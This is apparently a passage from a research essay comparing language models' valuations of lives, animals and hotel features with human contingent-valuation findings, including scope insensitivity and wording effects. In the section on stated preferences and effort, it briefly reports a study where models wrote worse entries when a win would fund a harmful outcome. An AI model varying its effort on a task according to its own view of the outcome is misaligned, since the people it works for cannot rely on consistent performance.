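It is tempting to read the logarithm as scope insensitivity, but choices of this kind cannot establish that. Suppose that two groups have the same slope a. The model then prefers N lives in group X to M lives in group Y whenever

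N × e^(b_X/a) > M × e^(b_Y/a)

Someone who gave every life in a group the same fixed weight and multiplied by the number of lives would make exactly the same choices. The logarithm would matter if it also applied to gambles, because saving 32 people for certain would then be as good as an even chance of saving 1 or 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, but they tested this on a broad mix of outcomes.

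*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that each additional environmental unit adds the same amount to utility, so each unit is worth the same number of tokens at any scale. This assumption prevents the study from detecting whether willingness to pay stays nearly flat as the benefit grows.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices between two outcomes with DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Within any one religion, species or nationality, the models almost always ranked saving a larger number above saving a smaller one, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998.

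The number saved still counted for much less than the kind of creature. Based on Qwen3.6 Plus's choices, saving one human scored 2.15 and saving 60 scored 2.71, while saving one cockroach scored −2.49 and saving 60 scored −1.94. Multiplying the number by 60 added about 0.55 in both cases, but replacing the cockroach with a human added 4.64. This resembles Kahneman and Ritov's finding that a larger decline added the same amount for a loved species as for an unloved one. But their scale was in dollars and this one is not, so the choices could also come from a model that multiplies the effects of number and kind instead of adding them. Extending the curve until the scores matched would make one human worth hundreds of trillions of cockroaches, which is a good reason not to extend so shallow a curve.

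### Stated preferences and effort

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect what models do. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people from terminal illness. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the entries without seeing the promise.

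The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which chance could easily produce. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the panel could detect effort. Promising a harmful outcome made the work worse.

A model can rank saving 1,000 lives far above saving one and still act no differently when 1,000 lives are at stake. Its rankings may still affect its behavior in other cases. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Neither experiment isolates the effect of size, since *Value Leakage* compared recipients, and Zhou and Ackerman's preferred and less preferred outcomes could differ in the group saved as well as in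 the number.

The null result is limited evidence about payments to public goods. The models gave up nothing, while respondents to the bird survey at least imagined giving up money. A model that already writes as well as its prompt suggests also has no obvious way to offer more for a better outcome.

### A longer description of the same view

The price a model puts on something can change a lot even when all the numbers stay the same. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and several other features, and the researchers used 240 such choices to infer how much more the model would pay for each feature.

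Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view almost doubled the inferred payment for the view in Gemini and raised it more than fourfold in GPT-4o and Llama. Cutting the description of the hotel club to a bare statement that the user had access reduced the payment for the club by about half in all three models.

Some of the rise is reasonable, since a room with a sunset view is better than one with an unspecified harbour view, and the full description of the club mentions breakfast and cocktails. But a fourfold rise is a lot for a few extra words. Even without those words, GPT-4o's price for the view went from HK$116 to HK$365 when the researchers swapped the order of the rooms. The wording used to describe an oil pond could therefore affect a model's valuation more than the number of birds does, though the experiment can't show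 this directly because it varied the wording, not the quantity.

### Which readings the results fit

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including papers on contingent valuation, so they may reproduce a human pattern for a different reason. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about why the shoppers in Georgia answered as they did, but better evidence about how an AI system will respond to each kind of question.

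The results most support the idea that people express attitudes and neglect a number they see on its own. Models' ratings were flat when they saw a single sum but nearly proportional when they saw sums in a list. Descriptions also affected prices, and the kind of creature mattered more than the number of creatures. The results give little support to moral satisfaction, since ratings were flattest when a model imagined winning money for itself. This agrees with human studies that found embedding even for goods that helped only the buyer. The studies didn't really test Andreoni's warm glow, because no model gave away anything of its own.

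If poor questions cause flat answers, the carefully designed water survey should have produced a strong response to area. Neither people nor the two newest models that took it responded strongly to area, though they did respond clearly to price and distance. The results fit better with the view that extra units are worth little to the household, but the price of a single distant watershed makes that view hard to accept without an adding-up test.

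### The experiment nobody ran

None of these studies asked a model to price different numbers of the same animal, with each number in a separate conversation. Such a test would follow the design of the bird survey and would be cheap to run on the newest models. Alexander and Kling collected 16,200 votes for their study. The test should use new birds, places and numbers, because the original survey and its answers are widely quoted and a model might repeat them.

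Researchers could give each conversation one number, say 30, 3,000 or 300,000 herons, and ask either what a typical household would say it would pay or what the model would advise a household to pay. Amounts that barely changed with the number of herons would suit the first question better than the second. Other conversations could show all three numbers together, or say that the household already pays for a programme that saves 3,000 herons and ask about the remaining 297,000. If the amounts barely changed when the numbers were shown separately but rose in proportion when they were shown together, as the ratings of money did, a government's estimate would depend on whether an official asked about one project or three.

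The test should also include actions. Alexander and Kling point out that their models never pay, and that tests of AI agents would have to establish whether a model's statements match its behaviour. An agent could receive a fixed budget and a list of ponds, each with a cost and a number of birds, and decide which ones to cover. Its purchases would show how much it gives up for each additional bird, which votes and ratings cannot show.
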